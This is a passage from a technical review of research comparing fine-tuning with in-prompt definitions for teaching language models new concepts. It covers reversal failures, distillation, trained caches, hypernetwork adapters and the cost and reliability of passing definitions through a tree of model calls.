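sin x · 3x⁴ + 7x⁶ · meep(x)

The ordinary derivative is 12x³ · sin x + 3x⁴ · cos x, so a model that falls back on the usual rules of calculus will get a different answer.

The model had to infer these rules only from expressions paired with their derivatoids, given either in the prompt or in fine-tuning, and then transform a new expression. Some test questions combined types of expression that had not appeared together in the examples. With few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt. As the number of examples grew, its performance improved with fine-tuning but stayed about the same with prompting.

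This is the clearest sign in the study that fine-tuning makes better use of practice. But the evidence has weaknesses. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned on only three datasets for each number of examples, and they scored answers by their overlap with the correct text. In the example above, an answer with 12x³ instead of 7x⁶ would still match most of the correct line, so the scores don't show how often the model applied every rule correctly.

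The experiment also provides little evidence about definitions, because a few examples don't determine the rules. Someone who sees only that 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶ could equally conclude that the coefficient always grows by 4. A third condition that stated the rules in the prompt would have avoided this problem. Stating the rules helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal in the hidden-rule puzzles.

### New things introduced by a definition

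Two other studies use material closer to ordinary definitions. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on things that appeared after their training, such as new television shows and natural disasters, and on a few invented people. Each had a one-sentence definition, which the researchers either used to fine-tune the model or put in the prompt. The model then had to fill a gap in another sentence. For example, the definition describes *Dracula* as a horror serial, and the model has to complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" rather than "athletic".

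They used 170 handwritten questions of this kind and 1,000 harder sentences from Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia sentences, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. As a control, they also put an unrelated definition in the prompt.

| | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | T5-large (770M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
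| **Handwritten questions, accuracy** | | | |
| No definition | 34.1% | 42.9% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the definition | 57.7% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Unrelated definition in the prompt | 27.7% | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| **Wikipedia sentences, perplexity** | | | |
| No definition | 38.8 | 17.0 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the definition | 36.8 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
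| Definition in the prompt | 22.5 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
| Unrelated definition in the prompt | 55.1 | 15.8 | 56.3 |

On the handwritten questions, fine-tuning on the new material worked nearly as well as putting it in the prompt for two of the three models. On real sentences, fine-tuning barely helped, while putting the material in the prompt helped considerably. Fine-tuning also lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy on questions about other things from 34.1% to 18.3%.

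Fine-tuning helped mainly when the definition contained the missing words. Onoe and colleagues found the same pattern when the definition was in the prompt, and on the Wikipedia sentences it was even stronger. When the definition didn't contain the answer, putting it in the prompt usually made little difference. Much of the prompt's advantage in this test therefore comes from copying words from the definition rather than reasoning from it. Fine-tuned models could also reproduce these words, but less reliably. On Wikipedia sentences whose missing words were in the definition, GPT-Neo's perplexity fell from 21.1 to 12.1 after fine-tuning and to 3.2 with the definition in the prompt.

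The fine-tuning also used only one sentence, in one wording. Judging by the chatbot experiment, adding paraphrases would probably have improved the results.

### Changed functions in programming libraries

Programmers face a practical version of this problem when a library changes after a model is trained. For *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 functions from common Python packages, and 670 programming problems in which the changes are useful. For example, `numpy.argsort` works out the order that would sort a list, and one change adds a `reverse` option for sorting from largest to smallest.

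A solution counted only if it passed all the tests with the changed function installed and failed at least one with the old function. This rules out programs that never use the change. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Model | No information | Documentation in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the documentation | Fine-tuned on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | not tested | not tested |
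| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | not tested | not tested |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 6.7B | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

The two documentation columns are the fair comparison because the model gets the same text in both. Fine-tuning on the text did not help the three small models, and putting it in the prompt helped them only a little. The two large models made far better use of it.

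With documentation, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 wrote programs that passed all the tests for 50.9% of the problems, but only 11.8% of its attempts depended on the changed function. Most of its correct programs got the right result in an older way, for instance by sorting normally and then reversing the list. GPT-4 did this too, though less often. The instructions asked for the updated function, so these programs failed to follow the prompt. But this failure is closer to overlooking the function than to being unable to use it, so the small models' low scores don't mean that they misunderstood the documentation.

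Fine-tuning on solved problems worked much better than putting documentation in the prompt. The training set for each change contained two solved problems that used it, each repeated, plus a pair for some other change. Nobody put the same solved problems in the prompt, so the comparison is not matched. Part of the gain was also unrelated to the particular change. In a smaller run, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 rose from 2.6% to 9.6% after training only on problems about other changes, nearly as much as it gained from the correct documentation. It presumably learned that it was supposed to use new features.

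The models that gained often became worse at ordinary programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 solved 67.1% of a set of these problems before the fine-tuning and 37.3% afterwards. CodeLlama's score fell by more than half, though the older DeepSeek model's score did not fall.

These results and the derivatoids partly support cousin_it's objection. Small models gained more from training on a few solved cases than from reading a complete description. The large gains from fine-tuning on Lean proofs are consistent with this, although they come from training on a whole field rather than on one new definition. But the objection is about what a worker can do with a definition it has just read, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only the documentation, solved about twice as many problems as the best fine-tuned small model. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune a strong model, so it is unknown how much one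 would gain from the same practice.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A fine-tuned model that fails to answer a question may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it for that question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities by training a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages.

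In the first stage, one copy of the model learned the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries only from statements such as "The capital of A is B." A second copy learned the same capitals from statements and four other forms, including a question and a short dialogue. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements. The researchers then asked for the new capitals in several ways:

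| Beginning of the request | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, but the first could reliably retrieve them only when a request ended in nearly the same words as its training sentences. It answered 98.7% of requests that began "I know that the capital of X is". Training for longer did not help it with the list-style requests. Before it saw any of the new facts, the second copy had learned to answer other kinds of request by training on different facts. Those earlier facts did not have to be true. When the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, the model still answered 63.9% of the list-style requests.

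Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the network's activations just before the answer. Copying these activations from a request that worked into one that failed raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, and copying them the other way reduced it from 99.7% to 2.3%. This is convincing evidence that the weights contained the fact even when the request failed.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with much smaller networks in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer network on facts about 256 made-up subjects. The network could recall the facts when the prompt used the training format, but not when it had to infer what to recall from example pairs like "Colosseum, Italy". After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it could also answer for the other half.

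Some of the gap between prompts and fine-tuning could therefore be a retrieval problem that a little general training would fix. Jang and colleagues use models with at most 1.5 billion weights in their main experiments, while a larger model with extensive instruction training has already seen many forms of request. One of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 60.3% of the list-style requests with no help.

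Reversals seem to be harder. The training set in *The Reversal Curse* included other facts in both orders. If answering reversed questions were a skill like answering list-style requests, those facts should have taught it to the model, but the model still scored zero. There were only 30 such facts, compared with 1,000 in the first stage of Jang and colleagues' experiment, so the two results might agree if somebody repeated the reversal experiment with more of them.

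### Fine-tuned models that reason before answering

In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to answer immediately. A fine-tuned model that can write before answering might recall the relevant facts one by one, then reason from them as if they had been in its prompt.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* tested this by training a fine-tuned model to write out its reasoning. The model improved substantially on inferences that require several facts, including on structures of knowledge it had not trained on. It also improved on the celebrity reversals, but still did worse than the model that had the sentences in its prompt.

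The successful attempts at reversal show why it is difficult. The model recalls a person's description, compares it with the one in the question, and stops if they match. It is searching through its facts in the direction it learned them, from person to description, rather than reversing one. This can work for a few dozen celebrities, but it is much less practical when the model has to find one person among millions, or the one lemma that fits a problem.

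Nobody seems to have published the same matched comparison for the strongest reasoning models of late 2026. Those models are much better at using what is in the prompt, so results from Gemini 1.5 Flash probably understate how well they use new material given there. They may also have become better at using what is in their weights. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey from February, still lists the reversal curse and difficulty combining two facts among the known weaknesses.

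### Why fine-tuning generalises less

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse comes from how a single training step changes the model. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look up either one from the other because both are present.

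Results from models trained in other ways support this account. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Training on each text both forwards and backwards also helped a great deal in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). But such methods may just teach the model two facts instead of one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that a model learns the reverse only if training makes it predict the name itself, and that it then seems to store the two directions as separate entries.

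Other researchers attribute the problem to how a model represents relations, and think better data can solve it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts. Some of the models developed an internal structure that links a relation to its reverse, and in those models a change to one fact carried over to its reverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. The curse is evidently not a fixed limit of models that read from left to right, although 50% is still far below what GPT-3 achieved with a fact in its prompt.

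Neither account explains the failures in which order played no part. In the first chatbot experiment, both the descriptions and the test named the chatbot before its task, yet GPT-3 averaged at most 6% across the seven tasks. *Latent learning* (2025) offers a broader explanation, taken from research on animal memory. Training adjusts the weights for the task at hand, so what a model learns stays partly tied to the original task or format. Memory of a particular episode is more flexible because it brings back the original experience, which can then be used in a new way. Putting a text in the prompt similarly gives a model the original text to use for a new task.

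This explanation fits the widest range of results, including the dependence on wording that Jang and colleagues found and the finding that documentation didn't help small models that had only trained on it. It is also the least precise explanation, and it doesn't predict how large the gap should be in a given case. It suggests keeping the original text and putting it back in the prompt whenever a question calls for it. A node that receives a definition in its message already has that text in its prompt.

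## Moving a definition from the prompt into the weights

Processing the same definitions for every request takes a lot of compute when they are long or used very often. Several methods try to store a definition in the model's weights so that the model behaves as if the definition were still in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the definition's text does this poorly, so these methods instead train on the outputs the model produces when the definition is in the prompt.

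### Context distillation

*Context distillation* uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the definition in its prompt and the student doesn't. Training changes the student until its predictions match the teacher's.

*New News* includes an invented operation, "addiplication", with the definition (x + y) · y. To distil it:

1. The model reads the definition and writes questions or other sentences about addiplication.
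2. The teacher reads the definition and one of these texts, and a program records the probability it gives to each possible next word.
3. The student reads the same text without the definition.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives the next word w probability P(w) and the student gives it Q(w), then

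KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) ln (P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum covers every possible next word. As Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write it, training looks for new weights θ′ that minimise the average of

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here c is the definition, x a question, y an answer and θ the original weights.

Suppose the question is the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28, and only three answers have any real probability:

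| Answer | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.05 ln (1/12) + 0.05 ln (1/6) ≈ 1.76 before training and about 0.04 afterwards. A student trained on this question alone could simply learn to output 28, so the method needs many different questions.

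Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict every word of the training text. Distillation trains a student without the definition to match a teacher that has it in its prompt. It has little effect on words that the definition doesn't help to predict, because the teacher and student already predict them similarly. The teacher also does the reasoning, and the student learns the result, so the student learns little if the teacher can't use the definition in its prompt.

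### Distilling one-sentence descriptions

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, applied this to the kind of material Onoe and colleagues had used to compare prompts with fine-tuning. A model wrote five short continuations of each new thing's one-sentence definition. The student then trained only on the words after the thing's name, to limit changes to the rest of the model.

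| | GPT-Neo, handwritten questions | GPT-Neo, questions about other things | GPT-Neo, perplexity on Wikipedia | LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distilled, own continuations | 61.8% | 32.6% | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distilled, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9% | 32.5% | 25.3 | 7.8 |
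| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 21.9 | 7.2 |

On the handwritten questions, distillation did as well as the prompt and did little harm elsewhere. GPT-3.5's continuations may have helped by adding facts missing from the definition. On real sentences, distillation achieved roughly half of the prompt's improvement in perplexity (lower is better), or a little more. Varying the continuations helped, with ten different ones, each used once, bringing GPT-Neo's perplexity down to 23.5, compared with 25.3 for one continuation used ten times.

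The student seems to learn more from the definition than from the continuations. As a control, Padmanabhan and colleagues took continuations written for other things, put the right name in front of them, and kept the right definition in the teacher's prompt. Perplexity still fell to 26.7, but it rose to 33.6 when they used the right continuations with a wrong definition.

The student can therefore draw simple inferences, for example that a horror series is scary. But completing a sentence requires much less reasoning than working through a proof or a chain of rules, and none of these models had more than 7 billion weights.

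### Questions the model writes for itself

*New News* tests harder inferences, with five multiple-choice questions on each of its 75 invented news items. In the most successful version of its method, called System-2 fine-tuning, the model reads an item and writes questions about it, then answers them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt. The model is then trained on the questions and answers without the item. This is a simplified form of distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's text instead of matching its probabilities.

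For larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family, this worked nearly as well as putting the news in the prompt for mathematics and coding, but it was less effective for the other kinds of news. Training on paraphrases barely helped the 14-billion-weight model. A worked answer shows how to apply the addiplication rule, while a paraphrase only restates it. The models could reason in writing during the test, so a correct answer can come from actually applying the stored rule. However, some of the generated questions may have been close to the test questions, and the reported scores are each model's best from several points in training, which inflates them.

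Training produces an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a program can load alongside the original ones. Even for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, the adapter takes up only 80 megabytes. Making it takes a lot of computation, though, because the researchers generated 1,024 conversations per item and trained on them four times.

### Storing a document as a trained cache

When a model reads a prompt, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and uses them to process later tokens. This key-value cache grows with the prompt. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

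Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replace a document's full cache with a much smaller trained one, called a cartridge. They start with the cache for the document's first few hundred or few thousand tokens, then adjust its values by training. The model's weights don't change, and the program loads the cartridge from a file instead of putting the document in the prompt.

They first trained the cache to predict the document's text. The model could then reproduce the document almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it did poorly on most other kinds of question. So they had the model hold conversations with itself about short excerpts, and distilled those conversations into the cache instead. On long medical records, research papers and a language textbook, the model then performed as well as it did with the document in the prompt, using 38.6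 times less memory on average. When they trained on the same conversations as ordinary text instead of distilling them, the translation score on the textbook fell from 33.5 to 24.9.

That textbook, the Kalamang grammar, has 484,000 tokens, far too many for the prompt of the 8-billion-weight Llama model they used. The cartridge scored 11 points higher than a prompt containing the first 130,000 tokens, and matched a prompt with a shorter version that people had edited for the task. But Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of this book comes from its translated examples. The cartridge may therefore have stored vocabulary and examples rather than grammatical rules that the model can apply.

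Training one cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

### Networks that write the update directly

Charakorn and colleagues avoid training for each document. They train a second network, a *hypernetwork*, on a large number of documents with the distillation objective. It learns to read a document and output an adapter for the main model in a single pass:

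θ′ = θ + H(c)

The adapters are small because they use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix instead of changing each entry separately. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, a full change takes 4 million numbers, but a rank-8 change takes only 2 × 8 × 2,000 = 32,000.

On 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the generated adapters achieved 86.6% of the score that Gemma-2-2B got with the passage in its prompt, and each took about a tenth of a second to produce. Distilling each passage with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes and achieved 65.0%. On the full tests, the adapters achieved 81% of the in-prompt score on SQuAD, 91% on a test of applying background information to a situation, and 66% on one that requires operations such as counting. These percentages include credit for questions the model could have answered without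 the passage, but the model can evidently do more than repeat the text. According to *vSFT* (2026), other researchers have since extended such networks to code repositories and skills for AI agents.

*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) looked at questions the adapted model got wrong but could answer with the passage in its prompt. On these questions, 46% of its wrong answers were the right answer to a different question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the model without an adapter. The adapter stores the passage's content but doesn't reliably link each piece to the right question. With a glossary, the model could give one term the definition of its neighbour.

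Derehag also trained adapters on individual passages with generated questions. The model became nearly as accurate as the teacher on answers those questions covered, and less accurate on the rest. Anyone who stores a definition this way therefore has to anticipate how people will use it, which isn't necessary when the definition is in the prompt.

### Training a single new word

A model represents each word or word piece in its vocabulary as an *embedding*, a list of a few thousand numbers that forms the network's input. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one new word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding. Because the other weights don't change, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't used.

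The new words stand for styles of answer, such as flattery or a single sentence. The researchers added "Give me a ~concept answer" to ordinary questions, where "~concept" is the new word, and trained the word's embedding to make answers in the right style more probable than the model's usual ones. They compared this with putting ten of the training examples in the prompt. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma-3-4B's usual behaviour and the training answers each method closed. A figure above 100% means the model went further than the training answers.

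| Style | Trained word | Ten examples in the prompt | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 71% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 49% | 127% |
| Average | 101% | 46% | 87% |

The trained word clearly beat the ten examples, but training it used 2,100 examples. Stronger models also needed far fewer examples. With the same ten, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%.

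The last column matters more for definitions. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what its new word meant, had Gemini summarise the replies as an instruction, and put that instruction in the prompt instead of the word. Even this indirect description did nearly twice as well as the examples. In a second experiment, the styles were topics to work into an answer, such as islands or payments. Gemma wrote the training answers itself, with the topic described in its prompt. Training the new word on these answers amounts to distilling the description into one embedding. The trained word did about as well as the description on four topics and somewhat worse on the fifth.

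Training a word seems most useful when nobody can write a good definition. One trained word stood for answers that a stronger model would find more probable. The model produced such answers 67% of the time with that word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt.

The method also has limits for ordinary definitions. When embeddings were trained on a single phrasing, the average fell to 75% in other phrasings. Training on several phrasings raised it to 96%. The model can read the new word but cannot write it. Hewitt and colleagues tested only styles and topics, so it is unknown whether one embedding could hold the definition of a mathematical object with several conditions.

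### Old meanings, side effects and interference

A redefinition trained into the weights affects every request, not only those whose prompt includes it. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a similar conflict with existing knowledge by distilling false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, into GPT2-XL. The model adopted 79.3% of them, but its score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 53.7 to 22.8. Distilling descriptions of new things had done little damage of this kind. Invented words are therefore probably safer than redefined ones in the weights, as they are in prompts.

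Hypernetworks have the opposite problem, in that they can fail to override the model's prior. As Wang notes, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that these failures are more likely when the prior is stronger. According to Derehag's summary of their explanation, an adapter pushes towards the new answer with about the same force whatever the document, which is enough to overcome a weak prior but not a strong one. Cheng and colleagues improved accuracy by strengthening the adapter in selected layers.

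Storing a document can also damage unrelated abilities, and the amount of damage depends heavily on the form of storage. Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same material as LoRA adapters and as caches of various sizes, then tested the model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew to about a gigabyte, but only to 54.3% with a cache of similar size. *New News* reports that as a model learned an item through fine-tuning, it sometimes became worse at answering questions with that item in its prompt, though longer training often reversed this.

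When a model stores many definitions in its weights, they can interfere with each other. In Derehag's experiment, the model scored 0.740 out of 1 with one document stored. Adding the adapters for seven irrelevant documents lowered the score to 0.198, and making each adapter weaker raised it only to 0.301. The same model scored 0.870 with all eight documents in its prompt. A model can ignore irrelevant text in its prompt, but every adapter changes the calculation whether or not its document is relevant.

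*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) found that adapters generated by a hypernetwork closely resemble each other across documents, while those from ordinary fine-tuning are nearly independent. This similarity could be why the hypernetwork's adapters interfere so badly when added together. Yang and colleagues got better results by merging the hypernetwork's intermediate outputs for each document and generating one adapter from the merged result.

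Other ways of storing several definitions work better. Padmanabhan and colleagues distilled up to 150 definitions in one training run. This did some harm to unrelated predictions in GPT-Neo but none in GPT2-XL. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined two separately trained cartridges end to end, and the model could answer questions that needed both documents. The severe interference therefore seems to come from adding up separate weight changes, not from storing many definitions.

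Derehag found the same in a commercial memory system that keeps notes about its users. Compiling the notes into one adapter gave 39.1% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for the notes as text and 27.4% for separate adapters added together. But the system scored 37.6% without those notes, so the match with text is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When storing a definition pays for itself

Let T be the one-off cost of storing a definition, p the cost of processing it in one prompt, and s the extra cost per request of using the stored version. Storage pays for itself after

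N = T / (p − s)

requests. If s is as large as p, it never does.

This example uses a 50-token definition and assumes for now that s is zero. It measures compute in tokens processed, counting each training token as three because training also requires a backward pass through the network. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on five continuations of up to 40 tokens, five times each, which comes to 5 × 5 × 40 × 3 = 3,000. Writing the continuations and running the teacher adds about 900, so the break-even point is 3,900 / 50 = 78 requests.

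The *New News* method uses far more compute. If each conversation has 200 tokens, training takes as much compute as processing 1,024 × 4 × 200 × 3 ≈ 2.46 million tokens, and writing the conversations adds at least 0.2 million. Dividing the total by 50 gives about 53,000 requests. However, the method that uses less compute achieved only about half of the prompt's benefit on real sentences.

Replacing a long document with a cartridge saves more processing time per request than replacing a short one. Making a cartridge takes eight processors half an hour, or 14,400 processor-seconds. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a server can produce text up to 26.4 times faster with cartridges, which saves up to about 96% of the processing time. At that rate, if an answer takes 5 processor-seconds with the full document, the cartridge saves 4.8 of them, and the total saving matches the time spent making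 it after about 3,000 questions.

Adapters can be generated so quickly that whether they save time overall depends mainly on how fast the model processes requests with them. In Derehag's tests with four documents per user, Qwen3-4B handling one request at a time produced only 0.80 times as much output per second with adapters as with the text in the prompt. At that rate, adapters would never save time, even if they could be generated instantly. With 16 requests at once, the model produced 1.66 times as much output with adapters. If a request takes one second of processing with the text, adapters then save 0.4 seconds, so four adapters that take half a second each to generate make up for that time after five requests. This excludes the time needed to train the hypernetwork.

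Many services can also keep the processed form of a repeated prompt, which lowers p, so the definition must be used more times before training breaks even. If the definition changes, the model has to be trained again. A definition introduced for a single proof should therefore almost always stay in the prompt, while a stable handbook that thousands of people consult may be worth training into the weights.

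Errors can easily outweigh the savings on a short definition. Suppose moving a 50-token definition into the weights causes one extra mistake in every 20 requests, and correcting each mistake takes another call of 1,000 tokens. The corrections add an average of 50 tokens per request, which cancels the savings.

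## Passing new definitions through a tree of model calls

When a node in a factored cognition tree produces a new concept partway through a problem, other nodes may have to use it within seconds and never again. Training the model on it would take too long, so the definition has to go in the messages between nodes.

### Following one concept down the tree

Suppose the top node, or root, has to count certain arrangements of the numbers 1 to n. In these arrangements, each number after the first is either larger than all the numbers before it or smaller than all of them. The root decides to call such a list "glenic". The list 4, 6, 2, 7, 1 is glenic, but 4, 6, 5 isn't, because 5 lies between the two numbers before it. The root then sends two lemmas to other nodes:

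- In a glenic arrangement of 1 to n, the last number is 1 or n.
- Removing the last number from a glenic list leaves a glenic list.

A node that receives the first lemma without the definition can only guess what the lemma means. With the definition, the proof takes one line, because the last number must be larger or smaller than all the others. The second lemma is just as easy. The root can then finish the problem: there are two choices for the last number, two for the one before it, and so on until only one number remains, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements.

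A node could easily misread "all the numbers before it" as "the number before it". Every list without repeats would then be glenic, and the first lemma would be false, since 1, 3, 2 would be glenic but ends in 2. The node might report that the lemma fails, or write a bad proof of it. If the message includes 4, 6, 5 as an example of a list that is not glenic, the node may notice its mistake.

If a node other than the root invents a word, the definition has further to go. The node must first pass it up to its parent as part of an answer, and only then can the parent send it down to its other children.

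### What to send with the definition

Results from single model calls suggest sending more than the bare definition:

| Addition | In the example | Earlier finding |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Why 4, 6, 5 is not glenic | Sixteen worked sums raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% |
| Basic lemmas | Removing the last number leaves a glenic list | Provers did much worse on TaoBench with new definitions that came without a library of lemmas |
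| A list of obligations | Cover n = 1, and give the count as a formula | GPT-5.1 solved 26.1% of CL-bench tasks after listing the requirements, against 22.6% without a list |

None of these results comes from a tree of model calls. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it measures how well one model can convey a concept to another. The sender labels texts by a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The receiver sees only the texts and labels, and writes the instruction it thinks the sender followed. The researchers then compare how new texts are labelled under the original instruction and under the receiver's.

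The best form of instruction depended on model size in a test of 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. No form worked for models with up to 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the concept works did best for 47% of concepts. At 70 billion, a combination of name, definition, explanation and examples did best for 66%. But adding four examples to the definitions of 449 concepts barely improved how well the labels matched.

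Examples may be worth the tokens they use mainly when they demonstrate a procedure, as the base-9 sums did. But Spangher and colleagues used familiar concepts, and the receiver never read the sender's definition, so their experiment provides little evidence about how well a node would use a definition of "glenic".

### What it costs to resend a definition

A tree of depth 4 with three children per node has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Suppose the root writes an 800-token set of definitions, about 600 words, and every other node needs all of it. The nodes then receive

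120 × 800 = 96,000 tokens

of definitions in total. This is affordable. On the disguised planning problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used about 65,000 tokens of reasoning on a single problem.

The message budget is a more serious constraint. The definitions take up 80% of a 1,000-token budget, which leaves 200 tokens for the question, examples and lemmas, but only 8% of a 10,000-token budget.

In mathematics, new definitions often build on other new definitions. Suppose each node above the bottom level adds 800 tokens of its own to the definitions it received. Messages to the four lower levels then carry 800, 1,600, 2,400 and 3,200 tokens of definitions, and the total is

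3 × 800 + 9 × 1,600 + 27 × 2,400 + 81 × 3,200 = 340,800 tokens.

The second set of definitions doesn't fit in a 1,000-token budget, but with 10,000 tokens, even the bottom nodes have two thirds of their budget left.

Nodes could keep the definitions in a shared memory instead of in their messages. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes systems in which agents leave information in a common space for others to look up, as well as systems in which they send messages in a fixed format. Nodes that don't use the concept could then skip its definition, but a node that reads it would still have to process all 800 tokens.

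Ought describes another option, in which a message can include a pointer to a worker as well as to a piece of text. One worker could read the definition and practise on some examples, and its parent could then give other nodes a pointer to the worker in that state. Each new question would go to a separate copy of that worker. This suits models better than people, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier state. The definition and examples also don't have to fit within the message budget, because each copy retains everything the worker has read.

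A program that copies a model in this way can reuse the model's key-value cache. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) extends this to different models by training a converter that turns the sender's cache into one the receiver can use, so the receiver doesn't have to process the text. But people can't read a definition from a cache, so the system should also keep the text for anyone who wants to check it.

### The chance that some node gets it wrong

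Independent errors compound across nodes as they do across the steps of a long derivation. If each node is 99% reliable, the chance that all 121 nodes apply the concept correctly is 0.99¹²¹, or 29.6%, and the tree makes 1.2 mistakes on average. If each node is 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to 88.6%.

These figures don't give the tree's chance of a right answer, because some mistakes are harmless and a parent may detect others. Mistakes near the top tend to do the most damage. If one of the root's three children drops a condition when rewriting the definition, the error reaches all 39 nodes below that child. A program should therefore copy the definition word for word.

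Checking and repetition can help a great deal. Starting from 99% reliability, the chances are:

| Arrangement at each node | Chance that no mistake remains |
|---|---|
| One call | 29.6% |
| A checker catches 90% of mistakes, and the node tries again | 88.5% |
| Three independent calls vote | 96.5% |
| Voting removes only 35% of mistakes | 45.4% |

In the third row, a vote is wrong only if at least two of the three calls are wrong. With an error rate of 0.01 per call, the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003. The calls should vote on how to split the problem before any of them delegates, because if every copy launched its own subtree, the number of calls would rise from 121 to 22,143.

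The last row is probably more realistic than the third. The three calls use the same weights and read the same message, so they may all make the same mistake. The 35% comes from Wu and Xiao's test with redefined words, in which 65% of a model's errors remained after a vote. That model had no definitions in its prompt, so the figure may differ for nodes that have them.

Shared errors affect the tree differently from independent ones. Suppose the model either misreads the definition at all 121 nodes, with a 1% chance, or reads it correctly at all of them. Each node is still 99% reliable, but the chance that no node makes a mistake is now 99%, compared with 30% when errors are independent. When the tree does fail, however, every node uses the same wrong meaning, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error. Spangher and colleagues warn against using consistency to judge whether a model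 has understood a concept, because a model can apply a wrong rule consistently.

A checker that reads the same message can make the same mistake. Lean for proofs, or a short program that tests whether a list is glenic, is safer because it doesn't depend on another reading of the definition. Someone still has to write the formal version correctly, but only once.

Asking a model whether a definition looks right may not work well either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could detect when a software term was used in the wrong context, but often failed to recognise incomplete definitions and sometimes rejected correct ones. Those terms were established, whereas a model checking a newly invented term has no earlier knowledge to compare the definition with. A better test would have the checker classify several lists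 and compare its answers with those of the node that invented the word.

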